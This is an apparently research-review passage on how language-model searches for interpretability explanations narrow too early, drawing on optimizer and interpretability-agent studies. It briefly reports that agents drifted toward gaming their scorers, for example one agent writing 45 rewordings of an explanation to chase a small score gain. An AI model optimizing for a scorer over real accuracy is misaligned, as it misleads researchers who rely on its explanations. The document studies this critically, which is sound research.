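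Judges also make mistakes, and random mistakes make a search look more varied than it is. If all 20 explanations belong to one family but the judge splits 10% of them between two others, the effective number of families rises from 1 to about 1.5. At 20% it reaches 1.9, which is almost enough to hide that the search produced only one family. Khan and colleagues compared language-model judges with people on the quality of 68 descriptions and found an agreement of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but sorting explanations into families is a different task, so agreement on it needs to be checked separately. Khan and colleagues also used two judges and kept the lower score. The equivalent here is to count an explanation as a new family only if both judges do.

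Clustering text embeddings takes less effort. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhang and colleagues measured distances between prompts this way. But embeddings can group different ideas that share words, such as "fires on 'so far'" and "makes a date more likely after 'so far'", and separate paraphrases that use different words. The number of clusters depends on a distance cut-off that the researcher chooses. Varied text can also hide a narrow search. In Ran and colleagues' work, the text of the best programs remained quite varied for three of four models, but the average effective number of families was close to 1.

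The third option is to compare what explanations predict. For equations and packing rules, Zhang and colleagues compared the outputs of candidates on a fixed set of inputs. Detection scoring already produces comparable outputs for explanations. If every explanation is tested on the same passages, the distance between two explanations is the share of passages on which their predictions differ, and measuring it requires no extra tests.

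This method can mistake a difference in breadth for a difference in idea. Both word explanations of the invented feature give the same result on 99 of the 100 test passages and differ only on "so far away". The first context wording accepts 45 active and 15 inactive passages. Suppose the better one accepts 48 active and 3 inactive passages, including all ten active passages without "so far". It then disagrees with the first context wording on at least 15 passages and with the better word explanation on 15. No distance cut-off can therefore group the two context wordings together and still separate them from the word explanations.

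The opposite error occurs when the passages are too alike. If every active passage contained "so far" and no inactive one did, the word and context explanations would agree on almost every passage. The test set therefore needs passages written so that the two explanations disagree, such as the earlier example about the crew laying track. Output explanations need to be compared using interventions instead. Paulo and colleagues found that their intervention score explains features that other methods miss.

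Labels are worth checking against behaviour even when they look sensible. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had a language model group the parts of known circuits by their written descriptions, then swapped weights between parts to see whether members of a group were interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the groups based on an agent's descriptions averaged between −0.13 and 0.07 across five tasks, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups and 0.02 to 0.21 for groups made by human experts. The descriptions therefore carried a little information about behaviour. The study grouped components rather than rival explanations of one component, so it is only indirect evidence about families of explanations.

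For most searches, a blind rubric is the best basis for the count because it can group explanations by their underlying idea. Comparing the explanations' predictions is a useful check. If two explanations have different labels but predict the same result on every passage, including the specially written ones, the scorer can't distinguish their families, and the difference in labels doesn't help diagnose early narrowing.

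Any rubric can still group attempts at the wrong level of detail. Ran and colleagues classified molecules by their scaffold, the core structure that remains when side groups are removed. One run kept many different scaffolds, but 90% of its last 1,000 attempts used the same strategy of building large rings. A rubric for explanations would make the same mistake if it counted "fires on 'so far'" and "fires on 'to date'" as two families, because both describe matching a phrase.

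### Where a reference score can come from

A planted feature gives the clearest reference for judging a search. The researcher writes a rule, such as "fire on 'so far' only where the text sums up progress", and gives the search the activations it produces. The researcher then compares the search's best score with the score that the true rule gets from the same scorer, which may be below 1 because the scorer makes mistakes. FIND, an earlier benchmark that Khan and colleagues cite, tests descriptions of black-box functions in a similar way. The researcher can also design the feature so that an easy family of explanations scores well at first, while a better family needs refinement before it scores higher. Real features are messier, so a search that succeeds on planted features may still fail on real ones.

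Circuits with a known function are more realistic. Khan and colleagues use 84 small models built from short programs, so the role of each part is known in advance. Famous circuits in naturally trained models are riskier, because the proposer may remember the answer. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 without running any experiments. Published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. One attention head in a small model had been labelled as attending to the previous token, but it attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 examples.

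An expert's explanation is a poor reference for a search that maximizes detection scores. On the 27 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne tested, human explanations averaged 58.0% on detection, compared with 80.9% for their agent and 85.1% for a standard one-shot pipeline. They argue that the human explanations were often more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. A search could therefore beat the expert's score with a worse explanation, and the comparison would show no shortfall.

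For most real features, the practical reference is the best result from many independent runs. Ran and colleagues' reference molecule was the best from 100 runs in an earlier study. But the highest of many noisy scores is, on average, higher than the true score. If 20 runs all end with explanations whose true score is 0.90, and each is tested on its own 100 passages, the highest score will be about 0.96. That difference is enough to create a false gap between the reference and the search being checked, so the winning explanation needs to be retested on fresh passages. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), in which agents look for the feature that matches a given concept, prevents the agents from accessing its evaluation set and an expert's reference feature.

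A higher score from another run proves that a better explanation is attainable, but equal scores don't prove that none is, because runs that share a proposer may miss the same explanations. Using several proposer models and prompts makes the reference stronger. Every reference also depends on the scorer. If detection gives output explanations low scores, a search that misses the whole output family will show no gap from the reference.

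### Two cheap checks

The first check is the unscored test suggested earlier, in which the proposer repeatedly revises its own explanation. Gurkan and colleagues recommend such a test for choosing prompts that keep a search varied. The proposer should see the same passages as usual, and about 100 revisions should be enough. A few chains per prompt will do, because repeated chains with the same prompt gave similar counts in their experiment.

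If many families appear when the proposer sees no scores but few appear in the search, the scored history is the likely cause. If few appear in both, the proposer's prior is a problem that a new selection rule won't fix. A chain can also stay close to its own last answer, so it also helps to ask for a first explanation in each of 30 fresh prompts. A family that makes up 10% of the proposer's first explanations has only about a 4% chance of being absent from all 30.

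The second check is to restart the search from scratch and compare the families of the final explanations. Suppose seven of ten runs on the invented feature end with a word explanation that scores 0.90, and three end with a context explanation that scores 0.95. If the context explanation still scores higher on fresh passages, the seven runs missed a better explanation that the search could find. This check needs no outside reference. Restarts take more compute than unscored chains but need no new tools. Haklay and colleagues found substantial variation between runs of the same system, so one restart is rarely enough.

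Agreement among ten runs is weaker evidence, since they may all follow the same prior. Runs that disagree but score equally well have not necessarily failed, because chance alone can decide which of several equally good families of explanations fills a run's history, as shown earlier. The feature may also have more than one meaning. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature for which their agent kept proposals with quite different meanings and never settled on one.

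### A controlled comparison

These checks can show that a search has narrowed and missed something better. To find out whether the top-k history caused this, an experiment has to change only the history. Both versions of the search would use the same features, proposer, scorer, starting explanations and number of scored explanations. One would show the proposer the 20 best explanations so far. The other would stratify the history by family, showing up to five of the best explanations from each and filling any empty slots with the next best overall. Both would choose the highest-scoring explanation they had tested.

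The main outcomes are the final explanation's score on held-out passages and the effective number of families. Stratifying the history automatically raises the effective number within it, so for a fair comparison the number should be calculated among the best 20 of all the explanations tested, in the same way for both versions. The effective number among recent proposals would show whether the proposer itself had begun to explore more. A separate blind judge should assign the families for these counts, so that errors in the labels used to build the history don't affect the result.

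A stratified history also contains lower-scoring explanations, which might help or hurt regardless of their families. A third version can test for this by shuffling the family labels before building the history, so that the prompt has a similar mix of high and low scores but no deliberate balance of families. If the version with the correct labels beats this one too, the variety of families is the likely reason.

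The features should include some with a known better family that is hard to reach and some where the obvious family is right. Stratification can only waste tests on the second kind, and the experiment should measure how many it wastes. Each version should run several times per feature, because a version may do better in a single run by luck.

The analysis should compare the versions feature by feature, because explanations of the same feature aren't independent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the features many times and recalculates the average difference each time. It found a gain of 24.5 points over an existing set of explanations on one measure, with a 95% interval from 20.2 to 28.8. Changing the history would probably have a much smaller effect. If the gain averages 0.02 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the experiment needs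 about 125 features for an 80% chance of detecting it.

If both the effective number and the held-out score rise, the top-k history was narrowing the search and making its results worse. If only the effective number rises, either the narrowing was harmless or the proposer couldn't develop the extra families within the budget. The researcher can use the planted features to tell these two cases apart, because they know which of those features have a better explanation to find. If the effective number doesn't rise, the stratified history failed to broaden the search, and the experiment hasn't tested whether more variety would help.

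## What tests of language-model optimizers have found

Most of the evidence on premature convergence in language-model search comes from outside interpretability, where models have searched for molecules, program code, equations and routes. Some of these problems have known good answers, so researchers can check whether a search missed something better. Ran and colleagues found that 55% of the runs they could assess had narrowed, stalled and ended well short of a known answer. But Zhang and colleagues found that the best optimizers gradually narrowed their search. Both results can be true, because a search can outperform the others by refining one kind of answer even if all of them miss a better kind.

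### How often searches settled too early

Ran and colleagues used three kinds of task. In molecule design, molecules get a score from 0 to 5 that adds up five properties, such as ease of synthesis and predicted activity against a target protein. In the network task, the search picks four or five nodes whose average state tracks the average of the whole network. In the graphics-code task, the search tries to speed up operations that language models rely on. A run could test 5,000 molecules, 10,850 sets of nodes in the larger network (a residence hall) or 200 programs.

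Most runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary search that also keeps a short written summary of what has worked. The researchers ran it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, and with the older GPT-4o on molecules and graphics code. They also tested three other methods. ReEvo writes reflections on its attempts, MCCE combines several language models and trains one of them during the search, and PiEvo keeps a written list of design principles.

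| Task | Runs assessed | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Residence-hall network | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Graphics code, four operations | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 161 | 89 | 37 | 35 |

The graphics-code row is derived from the published totals. At least limited support for harmful narrowing appeared in 78.3% of the runs, and strong support, which requires narrowing, a plateau and a gap, appeared in 55.3%. The lower figure is the better estimate, because a run could count as limited support without narrowing. Four Qwen runs on the residence-hall network counted as limited support, although Qwen's runs there still drew on about 99 effective nodes on average.

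These figures also depend on the choice of reference. The reference molecule scores 4.70 and was the best from 100 earlier runs, so a typical run would probably score lower even if its search didn't narrow. Still, all 20 ExLLM runs with the four newer models finished below 4.3, so the shortfall was usually large.

The results varied greatly by task and model. On graphics code, strong support ranged from 5 of 20 runs on one operation to 19 of 20 on another. By model, it ranged from 6 of 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 to 17 of 20 with GPT-5.4. On the residence-hall network, however, three of five Claude runs gave strong support, but only one of five GPT-5.4 runs did. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often a search for explanations would settle too early.

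### What narrowed and what kept varying

In the molecule runs, the 50 best molecules in a run contained the equivalent of about 40 equally common scaffolds after the first round of proposals. By the end, that number had fallen to an average of between 1.2 and 2.6, depending on the model. Progress had typically stopped after 23% to 62% of the budget had been used.

Many of these runs also proposed the same molecules repeatedly. With Claude Sonnet 5, about half of the first 1,000 proposals were new molecules, but only 7% of the last 1,000 were. Counting duplicates would have revealed the problem there, but not with GPT-4o, where 83% of all proposals were new, yet the ten best molecules in each of the five runs shared a single scaffold.

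The narrowing was even harder to see in graphics code. At the end of a run, the ten fastest programs had an average of 1.03 to 1.14 effective methods. Yet for three of the four newer models, 55% to 72% of the five-token sequences in a pair of these programs appeared in only one of the two. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 31%. Of the 80 runs with the newer models, 64 met the thresholds given earlier for narrowing and a gap, and 48 of those also met the threshold for a plateau.

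On the residence-hall network, ExLLM's written summaries showed some of the narrowing. One summary by DeepSeek allowed only eight of the 217 nodes, which reduced the number of possible five-node sets from about 3.8 billion to 56. A summary by Claude listed banned nodes and nine trusted nodes. It described the trusted nodes as having "zero error", a label that didn't come from the scorer.

Given these summaries, selecting high-scoring candidates is less likely to be the only cause of the narrowing. A search for explanations could narrow in the same way if it stores lessons from its own attempts. For example, if the notes for the invented feature included "explanations about the phrase 'so far' work best", the proposer could keep following that advice even if the program showed it a more varied set of past explanations.

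### What happens after a weak first attempt

The 80 graphics-code runs test the entry barrier described earlier. Whenever a run tried a new method, Ran and colleagues compared the first program using that method with the fastest program so far, then counted how many later programs used the method. They found 186 such cases in 70 runs. The other ten runs used one method throughout.

| First program with the new method | Cases | Never tried again | Median number of further programs |
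|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 3% | 59 |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 23% | 5 |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 36% | 1 |

The order stays the same among methods that first appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so a lack of time doesn't explain the pattern. Part of it may be reasonable, though, since a slow first program can suggest a poor method.

The expert's method is a better test, because the expert's code shows how fast the method can be. The method appeared 18 times in runs that had begun with another method, and in 16 of those cases its first program was slower than the best so far. In nine of the 16, it later produced the fastest program of the run. In one case, the first program took almost four times as long as the best so far, but one of the 63 that followed ran in two-thirds of the expert's time. In a DeepSeek run, the model tried the expert's method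 only once more after a slow first program, and its best program with that method took almost 11 times as long as the expert's.

When the expert's method began slower than the best program so far, it seems to have been more likely to succeed if it appeared early. It produced the fastest program in seven of the nine cases where it appeared within the first 16 attempts, but in only two of the seven where it appeared later. This would be expected if the entry barrier rises during the search, but the numbers are small.

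Sixteen of the 18 cases came from Claude Sonnet 5 and the other two from DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 and Qwen never added the expert's method to a run that had started with a different method, so lowering the barrier would probably have helped them little unless something also led them to propose the expert's method.

### Searches that narrowed without harm

The network task included a smaller case, a social network of 62 dolphins, for which the researchers knew the best answer. There are 557,845 ways to choose four of the 62 nodes, few enough to check every one. Each run could test at most 3,100 of them, or about 0.6%, but the average best error was still within 5% of the optimum for every model, and one PiEvo run found the optimum. None of the 25 runs counted as harmful narrowing.

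With GPT-5.4, the searches narrowed by similar amounts on both networks. The effective number of nodes fell by about 70% on the dolphin network and 74% on the larger residence hall network. But the average best error ended within 1% of the optimum on the dolphin network and at 2.9 times the published reference on the residence hall network, so the degree of narrowing alone would not have shown which searches had gone wrong.

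The other control was the graphics operation RMSNorm. Nearly all the runs on it narrowed their search, and every run still beat the expert. A faster method may exist, but these searches succeeded when measured against the available reference.

### Small improvements and novelty

Zhang and colleagues asked why some language models are better optimizers than others. Their eight tasks were finding a short route through 30 or 60 cities, writing prompts for summarizing or simplifying text, finding equations for two oscillating systems, and writing rules for packing two sets of items into bins. On each task, all models started from the same candidates and ran for 30 generations, usually with ten new candidates in each. Two runs per model on each task produced about 72,000 candidates in total.

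Every search used elite selection. The program kept only the best candidates, 40 in most tasks, and chose parents from the top fifth. The model therefore usually received two or three parents from the best eight, far fewer than the 20 instructions in OPRO's history.

The novelty of a model's candidates, measured by distance from the nearest earlier candidate, did not predict its final score. A model whose candidates were one standard deviation more novel scored 0.03 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate at which a search set a new best score was a much better predictor. A rate one standard deviation higher went with a final score 0.45 standard deviations higher. This rate explained about 20% of the variation in final scores, compared with 10% for the model's ability to solve the task without a search.

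This link is partly circular. All the searches on a task began with the same candidates, so a search that improved its best score more often would tend to finish higher. How often a new candidate beat its own parents is a somewhat less circular measure, and it also predicted the final score, even after the researchers accounted for the model's ability to solve the tasks directly and the size of its changes. Mistral-24B ranked seventh of the 15 models at solving the tasks directly but first after the search, which shows how much refinement can matter.

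The researchers also had a weaker refiner with similar direct ability write some of the candidates. As its share grew, results worsened steadily on the 60-city route and bin packing, and less consistently on prompts. This is better evidence that refinement matters, though the researchers acknowledge that the weaker refiner may have differed in other ways too.

Novelty helped most when the search was already concentrated on a promising region. In a generation with an average spread of candidates, one standard deviation more novelty was associated with 0.07 standard deviations more improvements. The estimated benefit rose to 0.16 when the spread was one standard deviation below average and disappeared when it was one standard deviation above.

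The age of the models and the selection rule both limit how far the study's results apply to current explanation searches. Every search used elite selection, so the results can't show whether the same models would have found better answers with a more varied set of parents.

### Whether the findings conflict

Zhang and colleagues compared the models with one another, scaling each task's scores by the range that the searches reached, so their results would not show whether all 15 models missed a better kind of answer. Suppose three models search for an explanation of the invented feature. Two of them refine the account based on the phrase "so far" and reach 0.90 and 0.88, while the third keeps changing direction and ends at 0.82. Comparing only these three scores would show that steady refinement works better, but not that all three models scored below the context explanation, which scores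 0.95.

The molecule results of Ran and colleagues allow a partial check, because they include both variety and final scores.

| System | Proposals that were new | Effective scaffolds at the end | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExLLM, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 2.6 | 3.98 |
| ExLLM, DeepSeek | 31% | 1.2 | 4.00 |
| ExLLM, GPT-5.4 | 33% | 1.9 | 4.05 |
| ExLLM, Qwen | 34% | 1.8 | 4.09 |
| PiEvo | 56% | 30.7 | 4.10 |
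| ReEvo | 53% | 2.7 | 4.16 |
| ExLLM, GPT-4o | 83% | 1.1 | 4.19 |
| MCCE | 66% | 1.7 | 4.29 |

The number of scaffolds at the end of a run is a poor predictor of its score. PiEvo kept about 31 effective scaffolds and scored lower than MCCE, which kept fewer than two. When the researchers gave DeepSeek a hint about the kind of molecule to look for, its runs matched the reference score of 4.70 but ended with only about 2.4 effective scaffolds. This agrees with the finding that good searches concentrate, although it is difficult to concentrate on the right family.

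Among the eight systems, those with a larger share of new proposals tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.85. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the systems differ in many other ways, but it conflicts with the finding that novelty doesn't matter.

A possible explanation is that the models fail in opposite ways. The weak optimizers in the study by Zhang and colleagues drifted between distant regions without improving on what they found. The newer models that Ran and colleagues tested on molecules repeated earlier proposals more often. If too much drift and too much repetition are both harmful, extra novelty would help the newer models more. Ran and colleagues suggest that later stages of training may have made some newer models more conservative, but they didn't test this.

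The evidence is somewhat mixed on whether a search should keep several good families at once. Zhang and colleagues found slightly fewer improvements, both in the same generation and in the next, when high-scoring candidates were spread over several regions. Keeping rival families therefore seems to reduce improvements in the short term, but looking only one generation ahead could easily miss the benefit. In the graphics-code runs where the expert's method eventually produced the fastest program, the search wrote between 18 and 160 further programs with it.

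### Narrowing without a top-k history

None of these studies changed only which past attempts the model saw, so none isolates the effect of a top-k history. Four related studies from 2026 have the same limitation, although two come closer to isolating the effect and show that a search can narrow without a top-k history.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, gave three language models the full record of their attempts to minimize an unknown function. In one test, the record held ten random points and their values. Each model's next proposal was closer to the best of these points than to the most recent one, even when the prompt told the model to work like a Bayesian optimizer, which also tests uncertain regions. But the prompts stated the best value on a separate line, which may have encouraged the models to stay near that point.

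Staying close to the best point worked well on some problems. Over 50 attempts, the language models beat CMA-ES, a standard optimizer that samples points from a distribution and updates it as results come in, on an average of 82 out of 100 invented functions. These functions had many low points, so a nearby one was often good enough. On 100 problems based on physical systems, where good solutions were more isolated, the language models beat CMA-ES on only 40. They explored about 22% of the search space on these problems, compared with 71% for CMA-ES. In an explanation search, the proposer could also explore too little, even if it is shown every past attempt.

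Redko and colleagues also found narrowing without any history. When they asked models to write graphics code for inputs of different sizes, three settings accounted for up to 78% of the matrix multiplication programs. Stressing the input size in the prompt made no measurable difference, although the usual settings made some programs up to 1.76 times slower than necessary. This is a clear example of a strong prior, which changing the history might not overcome.

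*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the effect of history. It compared agents with and without memory, using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The agent with memory, Reflexion, writes a reflection after each game and reads its past reflections before the next. In a small maze, Reflexion settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80, which the agent without memory sometimes found. In most of the three text adventure games that the study examined closely, Reflexion had a higher average score but a lower maximum. The maximum matters more for an explanation search, which keeps only its best result.

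Reflexion's memory covered failures as well as successes, so it wasn't a top-k history. The memory's format also affected performance. On tasks set on a Reddit-like website, the agent scored 45.7 without memory, 36.2 with reflections and 53.8 with transcripts of earlier attempts. In the text games, reflections worked better than transcripts. A test of top-k histories would therefore need to keep the format the same and vary only which entries are included.

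Li and colleagues built APEX to keep a map of directions the agent has tried and those it has seen but not pursued. It had the highest average in each of the nine games they tested. When they removed the step that adds untried directions, the average fell from 73 to 65 in one game, from 46 to 24 in another and from 29 to 5 in a third. A search for explanations could keep a similar list of families of explanations it has not yet tested.

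Groups of models can also narrow their range of ideas without any scores to guide them. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of language-model agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which uses the similarity between proposals to calculate an effective number of distinct ideas. Groups playing early-career researchers scored 8.08. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, though their proposals were rated somewhat higher in quality.

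Increasing the group from three agents to seven added little diversity. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to how the agents interact. The study did not select by score, so it did not test top-k histories, but its results suggest that several proposers should work separately if the aim is to get different explanations.

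Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, start from the view that repeated refinement of graphics code becomes a greedy search around recent successes. Their system keeps the best program in each of 64 categories, and it produced code that ran 2.3 times as fast as the baseline on average. It also evolves its prompts and tunes the programs' settings, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of the categories alone. Wiedemann and colleagues also describe how failed attempts gradually come to dominate the prompt when histories are long. A top-k history leaves out most of those failures, so replacing it with the full record could create this problem without broadening the search.

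## What interpretability agents have done in practice

None of the published interpretability agents keeps a strict top-k history, but they also tend to reword one idea. Besides proposing explanations, these agents can run experiments in which they write their own test sentences, measure how strongly a feature fires on them, and in some cases amplify the feature while the model generates text.

Four of the agents are described in enough published detail to compare: the agent built by Parkhamchuk and Payne, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent, the agent in *SAGE*, and HyVE, by Khan and colleagues. The first three explain single features, while HyVE explains the parts of circuits. Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on AgenticInterpBench, their benchmark of 84 small circuits with 163 labelled parts.

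| Agent | What the proposer sees | What happens to rival explanations | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | The whole run so far, plus notes that it saves | They remain only in the transcript and the notes | After final tests of how widely the explanation holds |
| InterpAgent | Strongly activating passages, the latest explanation, its failed tests and a critic's comments | The program ranks them all on seven metrics | When the top explanation and its rank settle and new tests find no more false alarms, or the budget ends |
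| *SAGE* | Ten strongly activating passages and the results of earlier tests | Each goes through its own series of tests | When the agent has accepted or rejected every explanation, or reaches the turn limit |
| HyVE | Its observations, examples of the task and the explanations it has refuted | It works on one explanation at a time | At the first explanation that passes a test, or after three tries |

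None of the four systems sorts explanations into families, but their designs should narrow the search in different ways. In *SAGE*, a new explanation can stay in the search without outscoring refined ones. InterpAgent mostly revises its latest explanation, so its runs resemble the chains of program rewrites described earlier, in which most models soon returned to structures they had already produced. HyVE's history contains failures instead of the successes that a top-k history contains.

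### Forty-five rewordings in a row

To find where one-shot explanations go wrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne first read the explanations that Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline, had written for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B. They judged that 19 explanations failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described a feature's inputs when the feature was really about the model's next word. Three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words to describe a pattern the researchers could state in 14. The remaining two were wrong. For example, one described a feature as detecting "short substrings", but the feature fires on tokens ending in "u".

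The researchers then gave an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, tools to address these failures. The tools let it examine weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences meant to disprove its current explanation, amplify the feature, and request a score at any point. The researchers compared its explanations of 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human experts, who could test prompts and amplify features on Neuronpedia, a public website for examining features.

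| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The embedding test checks whether the text of an explanation is closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones. The agent's average score on the three tests was no better than that of a single guess, despite its experiments and revisions. Its scores correlated with Delphi's at 0.81 across the features. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that the agent and Delphi converge on similar explanations, although the correlation could also arise because some features are hard to explain by any method.

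The transcripts reveal more about the search than the averages do. On one feature, the agent first suspected several unrelated meanings and tested four theories in five rounds. It then stopped experimenting and wrote the 45 rewordings mentioned earlier to try for a 2% gain. The final explanation scored 73.1% on the embedding test, well below the agent's average.

A human expert instead proposed that this feature fires on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. This explanation held up in manual testing but scored only 30.5% on detection, which is worse than guessing. Even if the agent had proposed it, a search that ranked explanations by detection score would have rejected it.

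Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a general weakness in which the agent got stuck refining bad hypotheses instead of starting over. In several runs, it also reached a correct explanation but kept refining it and finished with a worse one. Saving the highest-scoring explanation can prevent that loss if the correct explanation scored higher than the final one, but it can't make the agent start over when its hypothesis is bad.

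Long transcripts contributed to the problem. Runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and the agent gave more weight to recent findings than to important early ones. Letting it save observations and reread them before writing its final explanation consistently improved the result. But in the molecule and network searches discussed earlier, written summaries seem to have narrowed the search further. The content of the notes may explain the difference, since an observation that a feature does not activate on "so far away" leaves open every family of explanations consistent with it, while advice about which explanations work best does not.

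When the agent did run tests, it could switch to a different family of explanations. Delphi had explained one feature as firing on the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns related to television, an explanation it could not have reached by rewording Delphi's.

The agent produced almost no explanations that described a feature by its effect on the output. The researchers had built the amplification tool specifically to reveal features best explained this way, but the agent rarely used it because what it learned there didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. A human expert explained one such feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%.

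The same pressure affected the agent's design. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's because that style scored higher. Tuning a proposer's prompt by average score may narrow all future searches, and checking any single run would not reveal this.

A much simpler script got the best scores, beating both Delphi and the agent. It tried several explanation strategies on each feature and kept the highest-scoring result. This suggests that, for a given budget, trying several different starts can find higher-scoring explanations than refining one at length. But some of the script's lead may be luck, because it took the highest of several noisy scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne also concluded that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer, so the script's higher scores are not evidence that its explanations were more accurate.

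### Does refinement beat the first explanation?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a more favourable result for refinement. InterpAgent scores each explanation on seven metrics. Five are detection, fuzzing, embedding similarity and two ratings by a language model, one of how well individual passages fit the explanation and one of the explanation as a whole. The other two are statistics that compare the feature's activation on sentences where the explanation predicts firing with its activation on sentences where it doesn't. The program ranks all the explanations on each metric, then averages each explanation's ranks.

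For each feature, the researchers compared a one-shot explanation with up to four refinements by the same model, and recorded which came first.

| Model | Features | One-shot explanation ranked first | A refinement ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |

These figures are weak evidence that refinement helps, because each original competed against as many as four refinements. If all five explanations were equally good, a refinement would rank first 80% of the time. The original won on 10 of 60 features with Claude, where chance would give 12, and on 62 of 300 with Gemini, where chance would give 60. With GPT-4o mini, the original won almost twice as often as chance would predict, so those refinements were on average worse than the explanation they started from.

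Runs that stopped early had fewer refinements, which would lower the 80% benchmark a little. But the fourth refinement still won on 13% to 23% of features in every set, so most runs probably went to the end. The models are also old, and the strongest of the three did best, so current models may refine better. A researcher could test this by comparing the original with only the last refinement, or by letting the one-shot method write five explanations too. The second comparison would also be fairer on cost. With GPT-4o mini, a refined explanation cost 34 times as much as a one-shot explanation ($0.0061 against $0.0002), although scoring the five one-shot explanations would add to their cost.

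Khan and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they switched off only HyVE's testing and revision. They then measured how often the agent worked out what a whole circuit does.

| Model | With testing and revision | First hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 24% |

Testing helped every model, but two improved very little. The descriptions of individual parts also improved only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent whose tests produce few useful results has little evidence for revising its explanation, however many attempts it makes.

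*SAGE* reports the largest gains. It covers 120 features from three models and uses GPT-5 for both the agent and the one-shot explanations. Generative accuracy, the share of new sentences written from an explanation that make the feature fire strongly, rose from 0.30 with one-shot explanations to 0.59 with the agent, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

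The two gains probably differ because the agent tests an explanation by writing sentences from it and checking whether the feature fires, which is very close to what generative accuracy measures. Still, both measures improved, so the experiments seem to have made the explanations more accurate. For example, the one-shot explanation of one feature was that it fires on English contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and concluded that the feature fires only on "can't", a useful refinement within the same word family.

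### Where rival explanations came from

InterpAgent's revisions must differ from earlier attempts "both semantically and structurally". This requirement had little effect for two features, including the informal-French feature described earlier, where only the first revision changed the family and the next three reworded it.

The metrics gave little reliable basis for choosing among these rewordings. All four scored 1.00 on detection, which used only five active and five inactive passages, but the statistics based on test sentences varied widely. In one revision, the feature detects French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal discussions about technology. In another, it detects informal French syntax and colloquial phrases in the same discussions. The feature fired more strongly on the predicted sentences than on the controls for the first revision, by 2.24 standard deviations, but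 more weakly for the second, by 0.72. The two explanations mean almost the same thing, so the difference probably comes from the test sentences that the agent wrote for each, and ranking rewordings on such small tests largely reflects noise.

The other feature ended with rivals still in contention. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked six explanations of it, and these were the top four:

| Rank | Explanation | Where it came from |
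|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding snippets and equations | The program that had found the feature |
| 2 | Terms related to medical research and methodologies | The one-shot explanation |
| 3 | Pharmacology and geometry terms, with a focus on compound or hyphenated words | First revision |
| 4 | The same terms in complex noun phrases, sometimes with Spanish word forms | Second revision |

The third and fourth revisions took the last two places and were also about scientific terms with particular word forms. Both leading explanations therefore came from outside the refinement loop. They survived because two separate procedures had each supplied a starting point. The instruction to produce different explanations mainly led the agent to add qualifications to one idea. Two features are too few to show how often this happens, but both suggest that the variety in a search depends more on its starting points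 than on such an instruction.

InterpAgent reports more than one meaning for a feature when at least two explanations score well, differ in meaning according to a language-model judge, and neither beats the other across the metrics. It reported multiple meanings for the feature that still had rival explanations, but not for the French feature. The program can compare only explanations that have been proposed, so if every explanation of the invented feature were about the phrase "so far", it would report a single meaning even if the output explanation would have scored well.

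Under another filter in its prompt, the agent abandons a feature if the first explanation is unrelated to the topics under study. This saves money when the aim is to find, for example, features about French. But a feature whose first explanation wrongly places it outside those topics may never get a second one.

*SAGE* deals with rival explanations more directly. It prompts the proposer to write several before testing starts, covering linguistic, semantic and structural aspects of the feature. The agent then writes a sentence to test each explanation and chooses one of four responses. It accepts the explanation if the feature fires as predicted, refines it after a partial match, and rejects it after repeated failures. If the result contradicts the prediction, it can also keep the explanation and try a different sentence, so that an explanation isn't dropped because of one unlucky test. The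 paper calls this option "refute". A final review step combines all the accepted explanations.

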